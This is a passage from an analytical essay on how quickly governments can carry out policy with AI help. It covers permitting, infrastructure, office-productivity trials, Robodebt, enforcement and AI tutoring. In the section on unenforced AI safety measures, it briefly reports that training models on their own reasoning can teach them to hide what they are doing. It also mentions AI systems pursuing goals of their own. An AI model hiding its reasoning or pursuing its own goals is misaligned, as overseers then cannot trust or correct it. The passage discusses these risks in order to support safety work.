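Governments are starting to use the same methods. In February 2026, Cognition launched a version of its AI software engineer, Devin, for replacing outdated government systems. The Army, Navy and Treasury already used Cognition's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder 'Devin' Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026). The Department of Transportation's 18-week software projects are another example.

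Sumner knew his program thoroughly and could decide when to release it. Few officials are in that position. Suppose an agency expects to need 36 months to replace an old benefits system: 12 to describe what it wants and sign a contract, 15 to write and test the software, 6 to get security approval, and 3 to train staff and move the records. If AI cuts the writing and testing to one month, the replacement will still take 22 months.

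Cheap software could also make the contract unnecessary. If the agency's own staff took three months to work out what the system should do and built it with AI, the total would fall to 13 months, and security approval would be the longest step. But the staff would need to know exactly how the benefit works, including exceptions that exist only in the old code. Civic Tech Daily's *AI Will Write the Government Software. Who Writes the Spec?* suggests that the description of what a system must do becomes more valuable to own than the code. California's agency could not have written that description in 2020 without first finding out how its own systems worked. AI could help by reading the old code, but officials would still have to decide which of its quirks the law required and which were mistakes.

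Most agencies will keep buying software from contractors for some time, under contracts based on the old costs. Federal News Network's *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work* (2026) describes three cents of AI spending replacing a dollar of contracted office work, but the government doesn't automatically get the other 97 cents. If an agency has agreed to a fixed price for five years, the contractor keeps the saving until the contract ends. Lewis's *AI in government* (2026) adds that budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save and push them to spend their full budgets by a deadline. When cloud computing became cheaper, she writes, the government rarely saved money.

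Budgets are also slow to adjust. Brookings says agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. For the year starting in October 2027, they would have begun around April 2026, three months before Sumner described his rewrite. The Pentagon also has to label its spending as research, procurement or maintenance. Modern software involves all three at once, because its makers keep improving it while people use it. The America First Policy Institute says this mismatch routinely delays purchases for months and sometimes stops them altogether. Since 2019, a pilot scheme has let some projects pay for everything from one category, but only Congress can extend it to other projects.

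### An official's time and a programme's time

AI assistants also speed up some everyday office work. In the most rigorous trial, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) gave 143 staff at Ireland's central bank either a document task or a data task. They first tested everyone without AI, then randomly chose who could use a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the document task, which asked questions about an insurance company's report, people with the tool took 33 minutes on average instead of 50, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored their answers 17% higher. On the data task, people with the tool scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. Those who had done worst on the first document test gained the most from AI.

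British trials were larger but less reliable. The Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day by comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. Staff again reported their own times, and many users had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen on the tool.

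The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) checked some of these impressions by observing eleven people at work, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot group summarised reports better and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the other group. They analysed data more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported saving time on such work. Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions, but the pattern matches the Irish results.

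All these trials used AI from 2024 or early 2025. Today's systems are far more capable, especially with data, so they would probably save more time on the same tasks. How people use the saved time depends less on the model. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that its staff had become more productive overall, though it collected little data on this. Some staff said they had spent the time on strategy, and others had gone to training sessions or taken a lunchtime walk. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 79% of users said AI made them more productive, but only 29% said their employers expected more of them.

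AI can improve decisions too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who were checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. The AI was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. On most requirements, people working with the AI did better still, and they caught most of its mistakes. Fewer errors could shorten a programme by reducing appeals, but that wouldn't show up in a count of minutes per task.

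A small time saving can greatly shorten a programme if it comes at the step where work is piling up. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models access to SNAP, the American food assistance programme, as a queue, and AI could shorten the time each case takes. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 claims a week, can decide 104, and has 400 waiting, so it needs 100 weeks to clear the backlog. The 19 minutes a day saved in the Department for Work and Pensions trial is about 4% of a working day. If staff spent all of that time on claims, they could decide about 108 a week and clear the backlog in 50 weeks. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, and the trial excluded staff in jobcentres.

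At other steps the same saving may achieve nothing, or even lengthen the delay. A legal office that can check 50 draft contracts a week keeps up if it receives 50. If AI helps other departments write 10% more drafts, the office receives 55 a week, and after a year 260 are waiting, so a new draft would wait more than five weeks. Giving the lawyers AI as well might solve this, if they are allowed to rely on it.

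Some steps also involve physical work. Lewis imagines the US government using AI to extract data from the scanned files of retiring federal employees. Many of the original papers are stored underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. She points out that if workers still have to find and carry each file by hand, pensioners will wait almost as long as before.

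## Building the physical parts

Some policies can't take effect until someone builds something large, such as a vaccine plant, a power line or a power station. A nuclear reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, shows how long this can take even when leaders want the result and money is available. TerraPower, a company Bill Gates co-founded, is building the reactor, and in 2020 the US government agreed to pay up to half the cost.

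TerraPower chose the site in November 2021 and hoped to open the plant in 2028. In December 2022 it postponed the opening by at least two years. The reactor needs uranium enriched to a higher level than ordinary reactors use, and the only commercial supplier was in Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that year. The company applied for a construction permit in March 2024. That June, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still reviewing the application, TerraPower started work on the non-nuclear parts of the plant. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that staff completed the safety review in 18 months instead of the planned 27.

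| Stage | Duration | Fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and application | 28 months at Kemmerer | Recording the weather at the site for at least a year |
| Construction permit | 18 months at Kemmerer | Public comment periods |
| Grid connection | Nearly 5 years from request to operation, for a typical US power plant finished in 2023 | Building new lines and substations |
| Equipment | About 144 weeks for a power station's main transformer, ordered in mid-2025 | Several months of manufacture and testing |
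| Construction | About 6 years at Kemmerer, if it opens around 2030 | Curing concrete, welding and inspecting |
| Operating licence and testing | 18 months for the licence, under the NRC's current limit | Loading fuel and raising the power in steps |

The grid figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the transformer figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Because the stages overlap, Kemmerer should take about nine years from choosing the site to opening, roughly half the sum of the durations in the table. TerraPower also made the grid connection easier by building near an old coal plant, which already had power lines and experienced workers.

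Much of the time in the table isn't fixed. Customers wait almost three years for a transformer mainly because the factory has to fill other orders first. AI could help with most of the stages, for example by designing components or planning the crews' work. But an instant permit review would have saved at most 18 months at Kemmerer, a sixth of the total, and nothing if the finished plant then had to wait for fuel.

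### The evidence on permits

Many people blame permits for slow building in the United States. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026) finds strong support for the view that federal permitting substantially hinders infrastructure, but no reliable estimate of how much. Projects differ too much to compare easily, and researchers can't observe the ones that developers never proposed because they expected trouble. Officials might also do many of the same studies even if no permitting law required them.

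The best-known of these laws is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they carry it out or approve it, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. A small detail can bring a private project under the act. For example, a developer who wants to put gravel in a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which requires a NEPA review, a review of any historic sites, and consultation about any endangered species the work may affect. Wetlands cover more than 5% of the contiguous United States, so this happens often.

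Bagley attributes most of the burden to the fear of losing in court. Many different people can sue, and an agency can always study one more alternative or consult one more expert. Since nobody knows how demanding a judge will be, agencies add studies to protect themselves, much as officials insist on all 300 security controls for a simple website. Some developers avoid projects likely to attract lawsuits.

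The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers*, published in August 2026, finds that 91% of energy-related federal actions go through the lightest review procedure, which agencies use for kinds of work that don't normally harm the environment significantly. But each action counts once, whether it is a minor repair or a long power line. Larger solar projects were more likely to get a closer review than smaller ones, so the other 9% probably include many of the projects that matter most to a national programme.

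Environmental impact statements, the fullest kind of review, have been getting faster. According to White House figures cited in TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work*, the median time was 2.8 years for reviews completed from 2019 to 2024, and 2.2 years for 2024 alone. The average in earlier figures was 4.5 years. The time is counted from an agency's public notice to its final statement, which leaves out preparation before the notice and any lawsuit afterwards. An agency could therefore shorten its measured time by doing more work before it publishes the notice.

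In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a two-year limit on its own full reviews and a cap of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex cases, according to Engineering News-Record's *EPA Proposes Revamp of NEPA Reviews*. Two years is less than half the old average but only about ten weeks shorter than the 2024 median across all agencies, so the slowest reviews would have to change most. The Clean Air Task Force found that the page limits Congress set in 2023 have had only a modest effect on length so far.

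Congress has since gone further with a permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades. The version the Senate passed sets deadlines for nearly every stage of a NEPA review. If an important permitting agency misses a deadline by too long, its head may not travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. The agency can't use a shortage of staff or money as an excuse, only events such as a natural disaster or a long government shutdown.

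*Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists just before the House vote, doubts that these deadlines will achieve as much as their supporters hope, and asks Congress to pay for more staff. Bagley also expects little from time limits, because they don't remove the risk of a lawsuit. An agency that has to finish early with too few people may produce a weaker document, which opponents can attack more easily in court. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study, which may speed up reviews more than deadlines will. Agencies will probably shorten their reviews only after they see lower courts follow that decision.

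### What AI has changed

AI has made some permit documents quicker to write. In a test that the Department of Energy (2026) described in March, an AI tool called Gordian converted a safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks. The tool also listed information missing from the original.

An expert who checked the document approved of its quality, but the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* reports that the tool still needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally stays between 500 and 550 degrees and must never exceed 600. A document that gave 600 as the top of the normal range would leave operators no margin for error, so someone who understands the reactor still has to read all 208 pages.

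For NEPA reviews, the main project is PermitAI, a set of tools for finding earlier studies, sorting public comments and drafting text. According to Department of Energy slides, more than 700 people have tested it, and research efficiency rose by around 50%. The comment tool processed over 2,500 comments an hour and cut the time needed by 94% on average, and its results were generally similar to those of experts. PNNL (2026), the national laboratory behind the project, also tested AI agents that draft sections of impact statements. It found the drafts promising but says they still need human oversight.

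These figures measure how long individual tasks take. If sorting comments took two weeks of a 26-month review, cutting that time by 94% would bring the decision forward by 13 days.

The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was shortening whole reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That is plausible, but the NRC had begun to speed up before it used AI much. In December 2025 it listed six completed reviews that had taken 99 months in total instead of the planned 122, a saving of 19%. At the time it was using AI mostly in pilots, such as one on an application for a uranium enrichment plant.

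Other changes explain much of the earlier improvement. When Kairos applied to build a second test reactor, commission staff reused environmental information from their review of the first and finished the safety review in 10 months instead of 14. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews and better management with cutting construction permit schedules by up to eight months. The commission also had to meet an 18-month limit set by the president.

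AI may be able to save even more time. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, estimates that an AI-assisted process could cut the time for nuclear reviews by 65%, if industry and government had the political will to adopt it. Kemmerer's review would then have taken about six months instead of 18. But the NRC needs enough experts to check what AI produces. According to GAO (2026), one of the NRC's unfinished priorities is having enough knowledgeable staff for licence reviews. FedScoop (2026) reports that in May senators questioned the push for speed because many staff were leaving while workloads grew.

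Critics doubt that anyone should use language models for nuclear licensing at all. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) disputes companies' claims about AI-written licensing documents. It also warns of conflicts of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres. An honest and highly capable AI would remove some of these worries, but the public might still distrust a safety case that an AI company helped write for its own power supplier.

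Writing documents faster may help less than the tests suggest when fear of lawsuits causes the delay. Suppose a full review takes 26 months: 12 for fieldwork and public comment, 8 for writing, and 6 for extra studies in case somebody sues. If AI cuts the writing to one month, the review takes 19 months. But if the agency orders twice as many extra studies because analysis is cheaper, and these still need fieldwork, the review takes 25 months, only one month less than before. Opponents can also use AI to look for flaws and prepare lawsuits at lower cost.

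AI could also help the agency by finding weak points in its review before a judge does, or by showing from past cases that a particular study has never affected a ruling. An agency lawyer who trusted that advice could safely leave the study out. The review would be shorter because the lawyer was less afraid of losing, which is the kind of change Bagley thinks reforms must bring about.

### What money and urgency can buy

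The AI industry is a test of how fast people can build when they have plenty of money and are in a great hurry. According to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion between them in 2026, after spending about $410 billion in 2025. Many data centres also avoid the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, doesn't apply to projects that use only private land and money and need only state and local approvals.

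Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre in Memphis faster than it could get enough grid power and the air permits for its turbines. In 2024 it turned an empty factory into a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need any, until the county approved 15 of them in July 2025. Residents complained about the pollution.

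Electricity has been harder to get quickly for the industry as a whole. By late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly everything it could produce through 2028. Turbine makers have reason to expand cautiously, because a boom in orders collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories. They know how to build more capacity, but they need confidence that customers will still want it in ten years. A buyer who guarantees to pay can provide that confidence, and a forecast from an AI with a very good track record might too.

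Memory chips have also become scarce. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI companies' orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available production capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than a year earlier, and shipments to fall by about 14%. In the short run, then, AI companies have bought chips that would otherwise have gone into phones. New factories take years to add supply. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in September 2022 and expected its first output in 2027.

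A buyer can pay to be served first, but not every buyer can do this at once. Vaccine makers had this problem in 2020, when they competed for the same materials and specialists. It could be worse in an intelligence explosion, because AI companies' demand for transformers, turbines and chips would peak just when governments needed them for urgent programmes. A government can order suppliers to serve its own projects first, as the United States did for vaccines, but other customers then wait longer.

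### Robots that build robots

Some people expect these shortages to disappear as AI and robots replace human labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human labour has always limited how fast industry can grow, because each extra machine adds less if a firm doesn't also find more workers. But if AI and skilful robots could do nearly all the work, they could mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots, and build the next factories and power stations. Those factories would then make the next round of robots.

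The two writers estimate from today's factory production speeds that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. They think doubling times of days or weeks may eventually be possible, because some living things reproduce that fast. This range is very wide, since output grows tenfold in a decade if it doubles every three years and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year.

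They expect a gradual start because people, perhaps directed by AI managers, would have to build the first capable robots. Costs should then fall with experience. They give the example of solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a fall of about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve, a model that costs $50,000 today would cost about $2,000 after total production had doubled ten times.

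They also don't expect the Earth to run out of materials or energy soon. People use energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and collecting the light that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much as they use now. This shows that growth could continue for a long time, but not that it would start quickly, because people would still have to make the solar panels and get permission to install them.

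Robot production shows little sign of such growth so far. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, and the annual figure had hardly changed since 2021. The number in use grew by 9% to about 4.7 million, and at that rate it would double in eight years. Makers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia. If that number doubled every year, it would take more than five years to match the current annual number of new industrial robots. These figures are weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who predict fast growth only once AI can control robots well, but they show that the starting point is small.

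### A thousandfold disagreement

Experts disagree widely about what would follow. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin spoke to Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at Coefficient Giving who has spent years talking to both sides. He said that some sensible people expect advanced AI to add 0.3 percentage points to yearly economic growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. At 1,000%, the economy would double about every three and a half months.

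Cotra thinks each side starts from a different period of history. Those who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without a visible jump in the growth rate. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth accelerate, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to 2% today. They explain this by a feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. AI and robots that could make more of themselves would restart the loop and run it much faster.

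Each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake, which may be why they still disagree after discussing it. The sceptics say people have predicted a great acceleration with every new technology, and that any neat story leaves out dozens of obstacles. The other side replies that sceptics assume there will be obstacles without checking how much each one matters. Cotra, who leans towards fast change, says specific bottlenecks might bring growth down from 1,000% but don't explain why it should fall as low as 2% or even 10%.

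The economist Charles Jones has given the sceptical view a mathematical form. He compares the economy to a chain, whose strength depends on its weakest links. In its simplest form, his argument is the speed-up formula for a programme, applied to an economy. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become infinitely productive, but can't easily replace the other tasks, total output grows by a factor of only

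1 / (1 − s).

Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2%. If a third of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by half.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a fuller model to American history. They find that automation makes growth accelerate, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. People still do some of the tasks in their model, which limits how much automating the others can raise output.

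The same formula shows why MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an explosion. Output can rise tenfold at 90% automation and a hundredfold at 99%, and the limit disappears if machines do everything. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines could do the last few per cent of the work. Jones and Tonetti base their answer on the pace of past automation, which may be a poor guide to AI that can do any job a person can. But laws may still require people to do some of the last tasks, such as approving a site or licensing a reactor, however capable robots become.

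Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how slowly organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) notes that factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, with the greatest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One reply is that AI could design new factories instead of converting old ones, and that competition would force slow owners out of business. This reply seems stronger for furniture than for vaccines or electricity grids, where regulators have good reasons to ask for tests first.

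The AI build-out has given each side some support. xAI's 122-day build shows that a determined company can move far faster than an ordinary schedule suggests. But shortages of turbines and memory chips show that the slowest suppliers began to limit the boom within two or three years, as Jones would predict. It would be more telling if AI and robots started to run transformer factories and the wait for transformers fell from three years to a few months while demand kept rising. That would be a strong sign that machines could remove such bottlenecks.

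For a government with a deadline, when fast growth would begin matters more than how fast it could eventually become. Cotra expects AI in the early 2030s that beats the best human experts at any work they can do on a computer. She thinks that within a year or two after that, such AI might control enough machines to make its own chips and gather its own raw materials. Binder estimated that the first doubling of industrial output would take several years. If both are right, a government that learns in 2032 that it needs a hundred new vaccine plants by 2035 will have to build them mostly with the workers, factories and power lines it already has.

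## Securing compliance and public cooperation

A policy may change very little if officials, firms and the public carry on as before, even when the government has passed the law, paid for it and built everything it needs. Many Americans refused COVID-19 vaccines when they were plentiful and free. Planners can easily leave out the time it takes to win compliance, because the policy is officially in force by then.

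Junior officials are often the first people who have to change what they do. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how teachers, police officers and welfare workers develop shortcuts because they have more cases than they have time for and rules that can't settle every case. He argued that these shortcuts become the policy the public actually gets. Suppose a new law entitles everyone who has been out of work for a year to an hour with an adviser. An adviser with 25 people waiting may give each of them ten minutes and start with those who are easiest to place, and the minister will still be told that the interviews are taking place.

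AI could do the adviser's paperwork and free up time for proper interviews. Software could also remove the adviser's discretion, which sometimes protects people. An official who sees that a rule makes no sense in a particular case may quietly ignore it or ask a supervisor, but a program will do neither unless somebody has designed it to.

The public's reasons for not complying also vary. A parent who doesn't respond to a letter about a child's vaccination may have decided against the vaccine, be unable to get time off work, or have forgotten the letter. A good argument or a penalty might change the mind of a parent who refuses, an evening clinic would help one who has to work, and a text message would be enough for one who forgot. The wrong remedy wastes time and can do harm. For example, fining parents who can't reach a clinic makes them poorer without getting their children vaccinated.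 Firms' reasons differ too. A large company may break a safety rule to save money, while a small one may break it because it has no engineer who understands the rule.

### Inspectors, fines and the chance of getting caught

Penalties work best on people who could comply but would rather not. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a calculation of costs and benefits. In a simple version, a firm that cares only about money will obey a rule if

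p × F > C,

where p is its chance of getting caught in a year, F is the fine and C is the yearly cost of complying.

Suppose 1,000 chemical plants each have to spend $50,000 a year on safer valves, and the annual fine for not complying is $200,000. Ten inspectors can each visit 20 plants a year, so a plant has a 20% chance of a visit. If inspectors always notice the old valves, the expected fine is $40,000, and breaking the law is cheaper than complying. The government could raise the fine to more than $250,000, or hire three more inspectors, which would increase the chance of a visit to 26% and the expected fine to $52,000. But a higher fine may need another vote in the legislature, and new inspectors take months to hire and train.

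AI might help sooner by choosing which plants to visit. If 400 plants are breaking the rule and AI can identify them all, inspectors will catch half of them with the same 200 visits, and the expected fine rises to $100,000. If all 1,000 are breaking it, targeting doesn't help, and the chance of getting caught stays at 20%. In this example, even perfect targeting makes the valves worth buying only if fewer than 800 plants are cheating. If a government doesn't enforce a new rule for its first few years, cheating may become so common that better targeting comes too late.

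In practice, many firms obey even rules that inspectors rarely check, because they fear accidents or bad publicity, or because they think they should. Research on crime also suggests that a higher chance of getting caught usually deters people more than a harsher punishment, although the two are interchangeable in the formula.

France has measured how much AI can add to detection. Homeowners there pay more property tax if they have a swimming pool, and many hadn't declared theirs. In October 2021 the tax authority began a trial in nine of the country's roughly 100 departments, using software that found pools in aerial photographs and compared them with tax records. By August 2022 it had found 20,356 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in extra tax. Early reports put the software's error rate at about 30%, partly because it confused solar panels with pools. Officials checked its findings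 before sending out bills, so most of these mistakes should have taken up some of their time without adding to homeowners' taxes. Pools are also unusually easy to detect because they show up in photographs, unlike undeclared wages.

### Robodebt

Australia tried to find undeclared income with much simpler software and far less checking. Its Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services proposed the scheme, the minister put it forward in the 2015 budget, and it began as a pilot that year. It covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

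The fault was in a method called income averaging. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. The software divided the total evenly between the fortnights. For example, a student might earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then find a job and earn A$26,000 over the other 13. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If that much income would have reduced the benefit by A$400 a fortnight, the student is billed A$5,200 despite owing nothing.

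Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This was unlikely to be true of people without regular full-time work, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Whiteford recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that when he noticed the problem in 2017, he thought officials "can't possibly have done that".

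Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for details. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that the figures were wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software could use the average to calculate a debt.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging in many individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that these decisions and several official inquiries failed to stop the scheme. The department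 could accept losing one person's case and keep using the same method on everyone else. In November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. The royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Mothers told the commission about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In May 2020 the government promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. Later that year it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action,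 and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Automation made an old mistake far more damaging. If a fifth of letters are wrong and it takes three years to stop them, an office that sends 20,000 letters a year will send 12,000 wrong ones, and an office that sends 20,000 a week will send 624,000. Automation sped up the letters, but complaints, tribunal hearings and court cases took as long as before. A government that uses AI to enforce rules faster therefore also needs a faster way to notice errors, and someone with the power to stop the system when they appear.

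Better advice might not have prevented this. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would probably be unlawful unless the law changed. The pilot didn't protect anyone either, because the people who could see the errors weren't the ones deciding whether to expand the scheme.

### AI safety measures that nobody enforces

AI companies, by contrast, have faced very little enforcement. In 2026 some campaigners for AI regulation argued that many ways to make advanced AI safer are already known, and that the main problem is that no one requires companies to use them. Competition discourages companies from adopting costly measures voluntarily, so in this view the measures will remain unused until governments enforce them.

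There is some evidence that known safety measures go unused. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates how well AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any AI company would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, has said that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the danger of AI systems pursuing goals of their own, but that he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will adopt. DNA screening is a similar case. It requires firms that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended it for years, and the US government's AI plan mentioned it in 2025, but a year later it was still not compulsory.

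Enforcement won't solve all of this. Even 59% is far from full marks, and nobody yet knows a reliable way to align superintelligence, so companies could follow every known practice and still fall short. Some failures also have little to do with companies being unwilling to comply. Anthropic has admitted that it accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning more than once, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing from the people who read that reasoning. Better internal checks would do more than a fine to prevent such mistakes. Small companies may want to filter out dangerous requests but have only a few safety staff, and each has to rebuild filters that larger firms already have. Free, ready-made safety tools would help them more quickly than an inspector could.

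When companies could act but choose not to, the size of the penalty matters. The EU's fines for AI developers can reach 3% of yearly turnover, which is about eleven days' sales. A developer that expects to gain a month's lead by skipping a safety test might decide the risk is worth taking, especially if it doubts regulators would notice. The EU's power to keep a model off the market is a more serious threat, if regulators are willing to use it.

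### Getting people to use what they are offered

Many programmes depend on people taking up what they offer. In training, for example, AI tutors could help people learn new skills faster, but only if people use them. Trials published in 2026 had very different results.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers pupils in 18 Tennessee schools who were behind in maths. Those in randomly chosen year groups practised on the Khan Academy website during their daily remedial sessions, and could click on an AI tutor called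 Khanmigo whenever they wanted help. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave younger American children an AI reading tutor and tested whether having a person there to encourage them helped.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Two other US districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths | Maths | Reading |
| Length | 8 weeks of lessons | 2 school years | 14 to 31 weeks |
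| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils had at least 12 hours | The median pupil sent it a message on a third of practice days | Without a helper, 39% of pupils in one district and 47% in the other never used it |
| Result | Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations | Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | Helpers increased use, but not reading scores |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of 60% of it. The gain in Tennessee would move the same pupil ahead of about 53%. Oreopoulos and Low found that the Tennessee gain was similar to what other research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

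The Tennessee pupils had free access, time set aside for practice and a teacher in the room. But they messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, and pupils used it no more than before. This should have helped if they hadn't noticed the button, so perhaps they didn't want help or didn't know what to ask.

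The quality of AI tutors is probably not the main problem. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Putting a teacher in charge seems to help outside Sierra Leone too. According to *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students learned 0.32 standard deviations more when instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The exams were mostly supervised and on paper, so students couldn't have had the AI answer for them.

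This comparison can't prove that teachers made the difference. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, which may have left more room for improvement, and the Tennessee pupils in the comparison group often had other maths software. The Sierra Leone estimate is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google helped run that trial of its own product, although an outside company wrote and administered the tests. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most, which would be a serious drawback for a programme meant to help people who are behind.

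Adding people isn't always enough. In the reading trials, human helpers raised average use by one to four minutes a week, when the company behind the tutor recommended at least 30. But support doesn't have to take long to arrange. The teachers in Sierra Leone had a single day of training, and their classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the researchers had asked for. A planner who wants people to use an AI service should budget for staff who build it into a lesson or an appointment, and should measure use from the first week. Tennessee would have looked like a success if judged by the number of accounts, since 96% of pupils there tried the tutor at least once in the second year.

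### Changing beliefs and changing behaviour

Access and support won't help much when people refuse because they believe something false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and give their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each person about that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

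In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tried to find out why it worked by running two more experiments with 2,193 Americans, removing one possible cause at a time. The AI was about as effective when they told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. They suggest that human debunkers could do about as well if they had the same evidence to hand, which few do.

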